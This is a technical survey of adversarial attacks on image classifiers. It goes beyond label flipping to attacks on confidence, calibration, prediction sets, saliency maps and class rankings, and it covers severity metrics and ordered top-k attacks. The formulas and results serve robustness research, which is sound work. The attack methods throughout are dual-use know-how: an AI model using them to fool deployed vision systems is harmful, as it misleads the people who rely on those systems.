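# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers beyond flipping the label

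## What an image classifier outputs and what an attack can change

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that uses a picture's pixel values to assign it to one of a fixed list of classes, such as digits, traffic signs or kinds of animal. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier's output wrong. An early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), reported that every image tested had a nearly identical version that the network misclassified.

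Most later work scores an attack by its fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, though this measure has critics. A classifier also outputs a confidence and a ranking of the other classes, and people use these scores to compute uncertainty estimates, sets of candidate labels and explanations. An attacker can distort each of these without changing the label. An attacker can also alter the image until it clearly shows something else while the label stays the same. The smallest change that works depends on how the network divides up the space of possible images, so researchers can also use these attacks to study that division.

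### From pixels to a label

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, 150,528 numbers in all, which makes it one point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. From those numbers the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

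The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_i$, and the confidence is that largest value. The formula doesn't ensure that a class with $p_i = 0.9$ is correct nine times in ten, even though people read the $p_i$ as probabilities.

All the images that receive one label form a decision region. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the top two classes tie. The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, so it is zero on the boundary. A level set contains all the images to which the model gives the same score for a class, such as every image with a probability of exactly 0.9 for "cat", just as a contour line on a map connects points of equal height.

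A classifier's confidence contours can change while the borders between its labels stay fixed. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by a single number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this leaves accuracy unchanged. Halving the temperature turns logits of (2, 1, 0) into (4, 2, 0) and raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867 without moving any border. Two networks can therefore give every possible image the same label but with different confidence.

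The same logit margin can produce different confidences. With a margin $m$ and $K$ classes, the confidence can lie anywhere from $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$ to just under $1/(1+e^{-m})$. For a margin of 1, the range is 0.58 to 0.73 with three classes and 0.003 to 0.73 with a thousand. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe softmax confidence as distance from the decision boundary. This intuition works well for two classes but less well for a thousand. A large distance in scores can also be a small distance in pixels, because a tiny change to the image can close a large margin if the network's logits change steeply with its input.

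Suppose a three-class classifier gives a picture of a cat the logits (2, 1, 0) for cat, fox and dog, and an attacker can change them to any of the other rows below.

| Logits (cat, fox, dog) | Probabilities | Logit margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 | Clean image |
| (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.1 | Still "cat", confidence down to 0.37 |
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 5 | Still "cat", confidence up to 0.99 |
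| (2, 0, 1) | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1 | Same label and confidence, runner-up now "dog" |
| (1.0, 1.1, 0) | 0.404, 0.447, 0.149 | 0.1 | "Fox" by a hair |
| (0, 6, 1) | 0.002, 0.991, 0.007 | 5 | "Fox" with near certainty, "cat" last |

The fooling rate counts the last two rows as equal successes and the three before them as failures. In the second row, the image has moved close to where all three regions meet. The fourth row has the same margin as the clean image, but its nearest competitor is a different class.

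### Uses that depend on the scores

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give. Their main yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

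$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is measured over a set of images, not a single image. For an accurate model, lowering confidence can increase ECE much more than raising confidence can. If a classifier is right on 95% of images, raising every confidence to 1 produces an ECE of only 0.05, while lowering every confidence to 0.37 produces an ECE of 0.58.

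In selective classification, the model may decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let it answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. A user can fix the risk and maximise the coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes fixing the coverage and minimising the risk. In both cases only the order of the confidences matters, so an attacker does damage just by raising the confidence of one wrong answer above that of some right ones.

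A conformal prediction set replaces the single label with a list of candidates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a basic method for building one. The user sets aside perhaps 500 labelled images, records one minus the softmax value of the right class for each, and takes roughly the 90th percentile of those numbers, $\hat q$. The set for a new image holds every class with a softmax value of at least $1-\hat q$, and it contains the right class with probability at least 90%.

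*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that the sets typically grow when the input is more ambiguous to the model. With a cut-off of 0.2, the clean cat picture above gets the set {cat, fox}, the flattened logits get all three classes, and the logits (6, 1, 0) get only {cat}. The 90% guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the ones set aside, but attacked images do not. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) therefore defines coverage under attack separately, as the probability that the ordinary set still contains the right label after an attacker has changed the image within a given limit.

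### The standard attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the ordinary attack as a maximisation under a constraint:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\theta$ the network's weights, which the attacker cannot alter. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three usual measures of this size: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one value. They add that none of the three perfectly matches human perception.

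An attack can raise the loss without flipping the label. In the table above, the flattened logits (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a loss of 1.00 and keep the label, while (1.0, 1.1, 0) has a loss of 0.91 and changes it. An attacker who could reach only those two points and chose the one with the higher loss would fail to change the label.

The cheapest way to raise the loss is a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

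$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM uses only that direction and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$.

They explain why such tiny changes suffice using a linear score $w^\top x$. Moving each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 (one brightness step in an ordinary image file), the score shifts by about 5.9, nearly six times the margin of the clean cat picture.

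*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the clean image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The FGSM step still works, but the argument's assumption that the network is linear along it does not hold in real networks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller strides of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

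$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Under L-infinity, it clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence is for the cross-entropy loss and may not carry over to attacks that maximise something else. They also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training, which fits the weights to images the attack has perturbed.

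Both methods need the network's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, which assume full access to the model. A black-box attacker can only query the model or develop the attack on a substitute model.

An attacker can also choose the wrong label in advance and search for the smallest perturbation that produces it, as Carlini and Wagner do. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label at all is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary. Computing this distance exactly is infeasible for large, normally trained networks, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimate it.

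### Goals other than a wrong label

The idea that an attacker might want something short of a wrong label is almost as old as the field. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, list four goals:

1. Confidence reduction: lower the confidence and so make the class ambiguous.
2. Misclassification: change the label to any other class.
3. Targeted misclassification: produce an input, possibly meaningless speckle, that receives a chosen label.
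4. Source/target misclassification: make a particular image receive a chosen label.

Their formal problem is to find the smallest perturbation that yields a desired output. This can be any output, so the problem covers all four. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they pursued the fourth. The list doesn't include raising the confidence or reordering the classes ranked below the first.

Later work filled those gaps and extended attacks to other targets. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, choose which classes take the first $k$ places in the ranking. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, raise or lower confidence without changing the label, and Galil and El-Yaniv lower confidence in correct predictions and raise it in incorrect ones. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*,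 attack the uncertainty score, for instance the variance across several randomised runs of the network. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, enlarge the prediction set. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, keep the prediction the same but change the saliency map, which shows the pixels that mattered most to the prediction.

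| Objective | What the attacker optimises | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip (ordinary attack) | The loss on the right label, as high as possible | Budget |
| Severity of the flip | Nothing new: researchers run an ordinary attack, then measure how bad the error is, for example how far the right label has fallen | As in the ordinary attack |
| Ranking | The size of the perturbation, as small as possible | The chosen classes, in the chosen order, in the first $k$ places |
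| Confidence | Lead of the predicted class over the next one, $p_k - \max_{j \ne k} p_j$, as small as possible (underconfidence); or $1 - p_k$ as small as possible (overconfidence) | Budget and predicted label $k$ |
| Uncertainty score | The score $U(x+\delta)$, as low or as high as possible | Budget; the label may change |
| Set size | A smoothed count of the classes that score above the right one, as high as possible | Budget; the label may change |
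| Explanation | The difference between the saliency maps before and after | Budget and predicted label |
| Changed image, same prediction | The change to the image, as large as possible or large enough to give it a new right label | The prediction |

In the last row, an image whose right label has changed while the prediction has not is an invariance-based adversarial example.

The right-hand column determines what we can learn about the network from a result. If the label stays fixed, the attacked image is in the same decision region as the clean one, so a successful attack shows how steeply the scores vary inside that region. If the label is free to change, the attack may have crossed a decision boundary, and a change in uncertainty could be a side effect of an ordinary label flip.

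Two of the formulas also don't do quite what their names suggest. The underconfidence objective of Obadinma and colleagues reaches its minimum as soon as two classes tie, which can leave the confidence at almost 0.5, far above the lowest possible value, $1/K$. Bao and colleagues do not know the defender's cut-off, so they use the score of the right class instead. Their smoothed count is then in effect the rank of the right label, so a set-size attack of this form is close to an attack on the severity of the flip.

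### What each kind of evidence can show

Some studies measure how existing attacks change ranks and confidences, as well as whether they flip the label. The changes in rank and confidence are by-products of these attacks, so an attacker who aimed for them could probably cause larger ones.

Experiments with purpose-built attacks close that gap, but a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. A success shows that the attack is possible for that image and network, and anyone can check the perturbed image. A failure may mean that the model is robust or only that the attack is weak. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) give this problem as a reason for standard implementations. Galil and El-Yaniv stress that attacks on confidence can succeed to different degrees. A reported drop in confidence is therefore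 a lower bound on what the perturbation budget allows, and a better optimiser might find a larger drop.

Neither kind of study can establish whether a heavily altered picture still shows a cat. That takes labels from people, and the answer may depend on whom the researchers asked and how. Direct measurements trace a network's scores along a line or across a plane through image space, without an attacker. They can be very precise about the line or plane they measure, but it covers very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions.

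As Carlini and Wagner explain, an attack gives an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound. A certificate is a proved bound on what any perturbation within the budget can do, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Usually, though, the bound is loose or the network has to be restricted. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, for instance, relies on networks whose scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. For these networks, it gives a smaller set and a larger one, and every prediction set an attacker could produce lies between them.

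## Measuring ordinary attacks by more than the label flip

The fooling rate doesn't measure how far the old label fell or how high the new one ranked before the attack. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) defines a metric for each. The old label's new rank (OLNR) is the original prediction's rank after the attack. The new label's old rank (NLOR) is the new prediction's rank on the clean image. In the cat example above, an attack that changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 6, 1) has an NLOR of 2, because "fox" was already the runner-up, and an OLNR of 3, because "cat" is now last. The published figures are averages over the images whose label changed.

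### How far the old label falls

Ganeshan and colleagues compared three versions of PGD that differ only in their objective. One raises the cross-entropy loss on the predicted label. Another widens the gap between the strongest rival's logit and that of the predicted label, an objective that comes from Carlini and Wagner. The last pushes the image towards the class with the lowest score. Each had five iterations and could change a pixel value by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255. The images were ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. On ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, the results were:

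| Attack | Fooling rate | Mean NLOR | Mean OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD, logit gap | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature disruptive attack (FDA) | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The first two attacks have nearly the same fooling rate, yet one leaves the old label around 247th place and the other around 22nd. The logit gap contains only two logits at a time, so raising a third class above the old label doesn't improve it, whereas cross-entropy involves every class through the softmax sum. This probably explains much of the difference. The least-likely attack, by contrast, produces a new label from far down the original ranking but leaves the old label fairly high. Hitting its target would give an NLOR of 1,000, so a mean of 594 implies that many of its flips landed on some other class.

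FDA, which Ganeshan and colleagues designed to do damage on both counts, does not use the output scores at all. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes at each layer. At every position in a layer it averages the clean image's activations across channels, and it treats those above the average as support for the current prediction. (Some of them won't be, but the authors found the approximation usable.) It then searches for the perturbation that maximises

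$$\sum_i \Bigl( \log \lVert \mathrm{low}_i \rVert_2 - \log \lVert \mathrm{high}_i \rVert_2 \Bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{high}_i$ and $\mathrm{low}_i$ hold the attacked image's activations in layer $i$ that were above and below the average on the clean image. The perturbation weakens what was strong and strengthens what was weak, layer by layer. Across five normally trained networks FDA always had the highest OLNR, though PGD towards the least likely class had a higher NLOR on three of them.

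On an undefended network, a change of at most four brightness steps can move an ordinary photograph into a class that the network originally ranked 400th. Ordinary adversarial training did not remove this weakness. On two networks trained that way, FDA with a budget of 8 steps still had a mean NLOR above 500 and an OLNR above 570. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a variant that also encourages similar logits for an image and its perturbed version, was more resistant. At the same budget, FDA's NLOR was only 119 and its OLNR 82. With a budget of 16 brightness steps and ten iterations, cross-entropy PGD demoted the old label further than FDA did on that model, to 302nd place rather than 241st.

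A captioning test supports the idea that ordinary attacks leave much of the picture's content intact inside the network. Ganeshan and colleagues perturbed images using only a standard ImageNet classifier, then gave them to a captioning system that another team had built on a fine-tuned copy of that classifier. The captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 103 to 48 under cross-entropy PGD and to 4.9 under FDA. Captions of pure noise scored 2.8. After PGD, the classifier's label was wrong, but the captioner could still describe some of the scene.

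### Three measures of severity

*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) reports a broader comparison of seven attacks on four ImageNet networks: CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The comparison used 10,000 validation images that the networks classified correctly. Five attacks had an L-infinity limit of 10 brightness steps. The other two, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, minimise the size of the perturbation and have no fixed limit.

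Their first measure, the fooling rate at rank $K$, counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the old label below place $K$:

$$\mathrm{FR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{rank of old label } i \text{ after the attack} > K\bigr]$$

At least $K$ other classes then score above the old label. With $K=1$ this is the ordinary fooling rate.

The second measure, QI-Wup, asks how different the two labels are in meaning. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from general to specific, and the Wu–Palmer similarity between two nouns $a$ and $b$:

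$$\mathrm{Wup}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(\text{closest shared ancestor})}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

Two classes at depth 14 have a similarity of 0.93 if their closest shared ancestor is at depth 13, and 0.36 if it is at depth 5. A flip counts as severe when the similarity between the old and new labels is below 0.7.

The third, QI-Vis, is meant to capture visual resemblance. A network's last layer has one vector of weights $W_i$ per class, and the class's logit rises as the image's features line up with that vector, so Mopuri and colleagues treat it as the network's template for the class. The similarity of two classes is the cosine between their templates:

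$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{W_i^\top W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

Here a flip is severe when the cosine is below 0.1. This threshold is on a different scale from the 0.7 threshold, but about 95% of class pairs fall below each, so a flip to a random class would count as severe about 95% of the time on either measure.

Classes with very different meanings can look alike. DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, a severe flip on the WordNet scale because their Wu–Palmer similarity is 0.46. Yet both are round and knobbly, and their templates are more alike than those of 95% of class pairs. Context can also make templates similar. The templates for "yurt" and "alp" have a cosine similarity of 0.137, and Mopuri and colleagues suggest that this is due to the shared sky and landscape and the similar outline.

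### The swap of the top two labels

Mopuri and colleagues compared attacks by plotting FR@K for $K$ from 1 to 100 and taking the area under each curve. A value near 1 means the attack nearly always pushed the old label out of the top hundred.

| Attack | What it does | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One full-budget step up the loss | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
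| I-FGSM-LL | Small steps towards the least likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PGD | Repeated steps up the loss | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| DeepFool | Smallest change that flips the label | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C&W | Small change, in a mild setting | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| UAP | One perturbation for all images, built from DeepFool steps | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GD-UAP | One perturbation for all images, built without data | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

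DeepFool never pushed the old label below third place on any of the 10,000 images, and in almost every case it just swapped the first two labels. Its method explains why. DeepFool treats the boundaries around an image as flat. On that assumption, the L2 distance from the image to the boundary between the predicted class $y$ and another class $j$ is

$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_j)\rVert_2}$$

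The attack moves the image just past the nearest decision boundary and stops. The classes on either side have equal scores at the boundary, so the original label can hardly rank below second unless a third class's region meets the other two at almost the same point. This half of the finding follows from the attack's design and would hold for nearly any network.

In practice, the nearest region nearly always belonged to the class with the second-highest score on the clean image. By the formula, a class with a low score could still be the closest if its gap to the predicted class shrinks steeply enough, but differences in steepness seldom outweighed differences in score. This is consistent with the results for FDA and least-likely PGD, because many other regions are only slightly further away than the runner-up's.

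PGD has the largest areas, 0.68 to 0.83, because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and can use the whole budget to move the image far past the boundary. The new class may still be similar to the original, even when nearly all the evidence for the original is gone. In Ganeshan and colleagues' tests on ResNet-152, cross-entropy PGD had a mean NLOR of only 21. Mopuri and colleagues also ran the attacks on GoogLeNet with 800 pictures of dogs from 117 breeds, and the attacks that fit the perturbation to each image changed the label to another breed for a large share of the pictures.

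The areas are a flawed measure of demotion because FR@K can never exceed the plain fooling rate. An attack that seldom flips the label gets a small area, however far the old label drops when it succeeds. FGSM's area of 0.19 on ResNet-152 may be small mostly because the attack often failed to flip the label. OLNR avoids this problem by averaging over flipped images only, but it doesn't measure how many images were flipped.

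### Labels that absorb many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. GoogLeNet used just 17% of the 1,000 classes when it labeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images under UAP, one such attack. Mopuri and colleagues call the labels given to most of the images "dominant" and their classes "sinks".

UAP goes through a set of images, adds up the DeepFool perturbation for each, and regularly shrinks the total to fit the budget. Each DeepFool step aims at the boundary nearest to one image, and these boundaries differ between images. The sum can't follow all of them, so it presumably ends up as a direction that leads out of many regions into a few. Those few regions have no special connection with the images that end up in them, so the flips are severe. Both universal attacks scored higher than the image-specific ones on QI-Wup and QI-Vis,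 even though UAP's area under the FR@K curve was modest.

Mopuri and colleagues repeat an earlier hypothesis that dominant labels occupy a large part of image space. The 17% figure is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, and direct measurements of decision boundaries are a better test. The perturbation may also look to the network like an object of the dominant class and have more influence on its output than the rest of the image.

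An attack that processes every image the same way can work on more than one network. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) attacked networks with a single image filter, a 3 × 3 grid of numbers used to compute a change to each pixel from that pixel and its neighbours. Filters learned on one network also worked well on others. Warnecke and Rieck attribute this to the filter's size, because nine numbers can hold little detail about a particular model.

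However, the labels an attacker can force depend on the kind of network. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports how often a universal attack could force particular labels from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The attack forced "bicycle" at least 85% of the time on all seven networks tested. For "road", the rate was between 14.6% and 26.5% on five convolutional networks, but 93.1% and 87.1% on two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, which process an image as a sequence of patches. According to the paper, some classes are hard to force because they rely on colour or coarse features that a perturbation cannot easily imitate. If so, the two transformers must rely on something else for "road".

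### Weak points in the 2020 comparison

The 0.02 for C&W depends on the attack's settings and doesn't show that C&W can only swap two labels. Mopuri and colleagues chose a variant with an average perturbation similar in size to those of the other attacks. They report that a higher learning rate improved its results on all three measures, but that rates above 0.1 caused large visible distortion. The attack also has a parameter, $\kappa$, that sets how far the new class must lead before the search may stop. Ganeshan and colleagues got a mean OLNR of 22 on ResNet-152 by running a C&W-style objective with PGD's steps and budget.

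QI-Vis takes its measure of similarity from the model under attack, so a network with odd templates partly determines its own score. Mopuri and colleagues answer that their four networks agree closely. The similarity of a class pair has a mean variance of 0.0006, or a standard deviation of about 0.025, which is small compared with the threshold of 0.1. But most pairs have low similarities in every network, and agreement matters on the few pairs near or above the threshold. Mopuri and colleagues also justified the threshold with GoogLeNet's similarities and then applied it to all four networks. GoogLeNet had the least visual confusion. ResNet-152 had the most, despite having the least semantic confusion, and it's hard to tell whether its flips were worse or its templates were just more spread out.

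*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) gives some independent support for using templates. It compares template similarities with the ordinary mistakes of eight trained architectures, including ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin. Template similarity was a reasonable guide to which classes a network confuses, and a better one for networks whose templates reflect finer levels of the WordNet tree.

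Any single severity score can also mislead, as *Hier-COS* (2025) explains for scores based on class trees. Averaging only over mistakes favours a model that makes more mistakes but milder ones, while averaging over all images makes the score depend mostly on plain accuracy. In both cases, the values also depend on the tree's height and branching.

All four network designs date from 2012 to 2015, and the normally trained versions in this study have no defence against attack, so we shouldn't expect the exact areas to hold for current models. The explanation of the swap should still apply, because it depends on where the attack stops.

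### Severity on newer networks

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied attacks that transfer, meaning that an image perturbed against one network also fools another. They used seven networks, two of them vision transformers, and 19,025 images that all seven classified correctly. In 71.1% of 289,244 transferred examples, the wrong label had been among the fooled network's top five predictions for the clean image, and in 59.6% it had been among the top three.

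Many flips also stayed within the same family of animals. For canines the share was 84.6%, but 130 of the classes are canines, so a random wrong label would stay in the group 13% of the time. For felines, with 13 classes, the share was 51.3% against a chance rate of 1.2%, which is a much larger increase relative to chance. Tiny perturbations don't explain why the errors were mild, because the budget was large (38 brightness steps for PGD) and the C&W attack had to build up a lead of $\kappa = 20$. The stopping rule may explain part of it, since Ozbulak and colleagues checked the images at every iteration and ended the attack once one had become adversarial.

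In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) tested whether attacks cause worse errors than a classifier's ordinary mistakes. They used photographs of 1,010 species and scored each error by the height of the closest ancestor shared by the true and predicted species in the tree of life. PGD cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 29.64% to 11.07%, while the average height of its errors stayed at 3.25. That average includes the images the network already got wrong, so the errors PGD added must also average close to 3.25, which makes them about as severe as this network's ordinary mistakes.

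Attackers can also aim for more severe errors. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 11 broad groups and bars the attack from choosing a label in the same group as the original. Jeanneret and colleagues changed the loss in several ways to favor severe errors, for example by leaving nearby species out of the softmax sum so that only distant ones compete with the right label. Their most severe attack targets whole branches of the tree. Its flips were between 0.86 and 1.67 levels worse than PGD's, but it flipped fewer labels.

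The most detailed recent figures on that trade-off come from Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*. They aimed five attacks at the most and least similar class to the right one, on EfficientNetV2, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. With WordNet as the judge of similarity, the share of images that reached the chosen label was:

| Attack | Target | EfficientNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50V2 |
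|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | Most similar | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| C&W | Least similar | 4% | 24% | 11% |
| One gradient step | Most similar | 27% | 18% | 13% |
| One gradient step | Least similar | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| PGD | Most similar | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| PGD | Least similar | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The single-step attack changed the label on about nine images in ten regardless of the target, but with a distant target, almost all of those changes were to a class other than the target. The choice of target made no difference for PGD. Distant classes are harder for a weak attack to reach, but a strong attack can reach them easily on these undefended networks.

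Filus and Cruz-Duarte also measured how far the final label was from the right one, using a rank distance between 0 and 1. Across all attacks and networks, this distance averaged 0.12 for similar targets and 0.29 for dissimilar ones. It uses the attacked model's own class weights, so it shares the main weakness of QI-Vis.

Defences can also fail to account for the severity of an error. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, tested versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions, after adversarial training on specific classes such as "horse" and "zebra". The models did poorly when the attack targeted the parent class, such as "equine". A parent class has its own text description in CLIP, so its boundary need not match the outer boundary of its member classes. Training that pushes back the member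 classes' boundaries may therefore leave the parent's boundary unchanged.

Models that answer in free text have no list of classes to rank. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) evaluates an attack on multimodal chat models by scoring how closely a model's description of the perturbed image matches its description of a target picture. A score above 0.5 counts as success. This cut-off is as arbitrary as the 0.7 in QI-Wup, but the paper also gives the success rate for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 models, along with the average score, which needs no threshold.

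In most of these studies, the attacks searched for a new label and changed the ranking as a by-product. Ordered top-k attacks target the ranking itself.

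## Experiments that rewrite the ranking of classes

In an ordered top-k attack, the attacker chooses which classes take the first $k$ places and in what order. For example, a small change to a photograph of a lizard could make the network's first three guesses "teapot", "volcano" and "submarine", in that order. Zhang and Wu introduced the attack because an ordinary C&W attack can flip the label of every image and still leave the right answer in second or third place, so a system that uses the top five guesses would still include it.

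### The constraints on the logits

Let $t_1, \dots, t_k$ be the chosen classes. The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ such that the logits of $x+\delta$ satisfy

$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_k} > z_j \quad \text{for every class } j \text{ not on the list.}$$

With 1,000 classes, this makes 999 inequalities for any $k$. A larger $k$ makes the requirement more specific. An ImageNet photograph has 999 possible wrong labels, but about $8 \times 10^{59}$ possible ordered lists of twenty wrong labels.

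The target list in an ordered top-k attack never includes the correct class. A successful attack puts the $k$ listed classes in the top $k$ places, in the chosen order, so the correct class falls to place $k+1$ or lower. This flips the label and also counts as a success under FR@K with $K = k$.

*Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes an unordered attack with the weaker goal of pushing the correct class out of the top $k$, no matter which classes replace it. The method resembles DeepFool, but each step combines $k$ directions, one for each leading class that has to overtake the correct one.

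### Orders as cones in feature space

The last layer of a typical image classifier is linear. The earlier layers turn the image into a feature vector $h$, and the logit of class $i$ is $z_i = W_i^\top h + b_i$. Class $i$ then outranks class $j$ exactly when

$$(W_i - W_j)^\top h + (b_i - b_j) > 0.$$

The feature vectors that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a hyperplane, a flat surface in feature space. An order of classes corresponds to the set of vectors on the correct side of every hyperplane. If the biases $b_i$ are zero, doubling $h$ doubles every logit and preserves the order, so the set is a cone with its tip at the origin. Nonzero biases can shift the hyperplanes away from the origin, so the set is strictly a convex polyhedron, but a cone is still a good way to picture it.

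An attack succeeds if a small change to the image moves $h$ into the cone for the target order. Some orders have no cone. For example, if a network had two features and its class vectors were spread evenly around a circle, the top two classes would always be neighbours on the circle. ViT-B has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so some complete orders can't occur for any image. A list of twenty classes is far less restrictive than a complete order. Even where a cone exists, the earlier layers may not produce any feature vector inside it. ResNet-50's features, for instance, are never negative, so they can't enter a cone in which every vector has a negative entry.

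### Attacks that replace the inequalities with a loss

The logits are non-linear functions of the pixels, which makes 999 inequalities hard to handle directly. The first ordered attacks replaced them with a single loss and minimised that loss together with the size of the perturbation. Zhang and Wu built a baseline by extending the C&W loss:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{j \notin \{t_1,\dots,t_i\}} z_j - z_{t_i}\Bigr)$$

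Each term in the loss measures how far a target class's logit trails the highest logit among the classes that should rank below it. Suppose the cat picture has logits (2, 1, 0) for cat, fox and dog, and the attacker wants the ranking "dog, fox". Dog trails cat by 2 and fox trails cat by 1, so the loss is 3. It reaches zero once dog ranks first and fox second.

Their own method, adversarial distillation, specifies a full set of probabilities for the network to output. It goes as follows:

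1. Give the first target a logit of 10 and each later target 0.3 less than the one before.
2. Give every other class a logit near zero, slightly higher if its name is close in meaning to the targets' names.
3. Apply softmax to get a target distribution $P$.
4. Search for an image whose output $p$ is close to $P$, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / P_i)$ together with the size of the perturbation.

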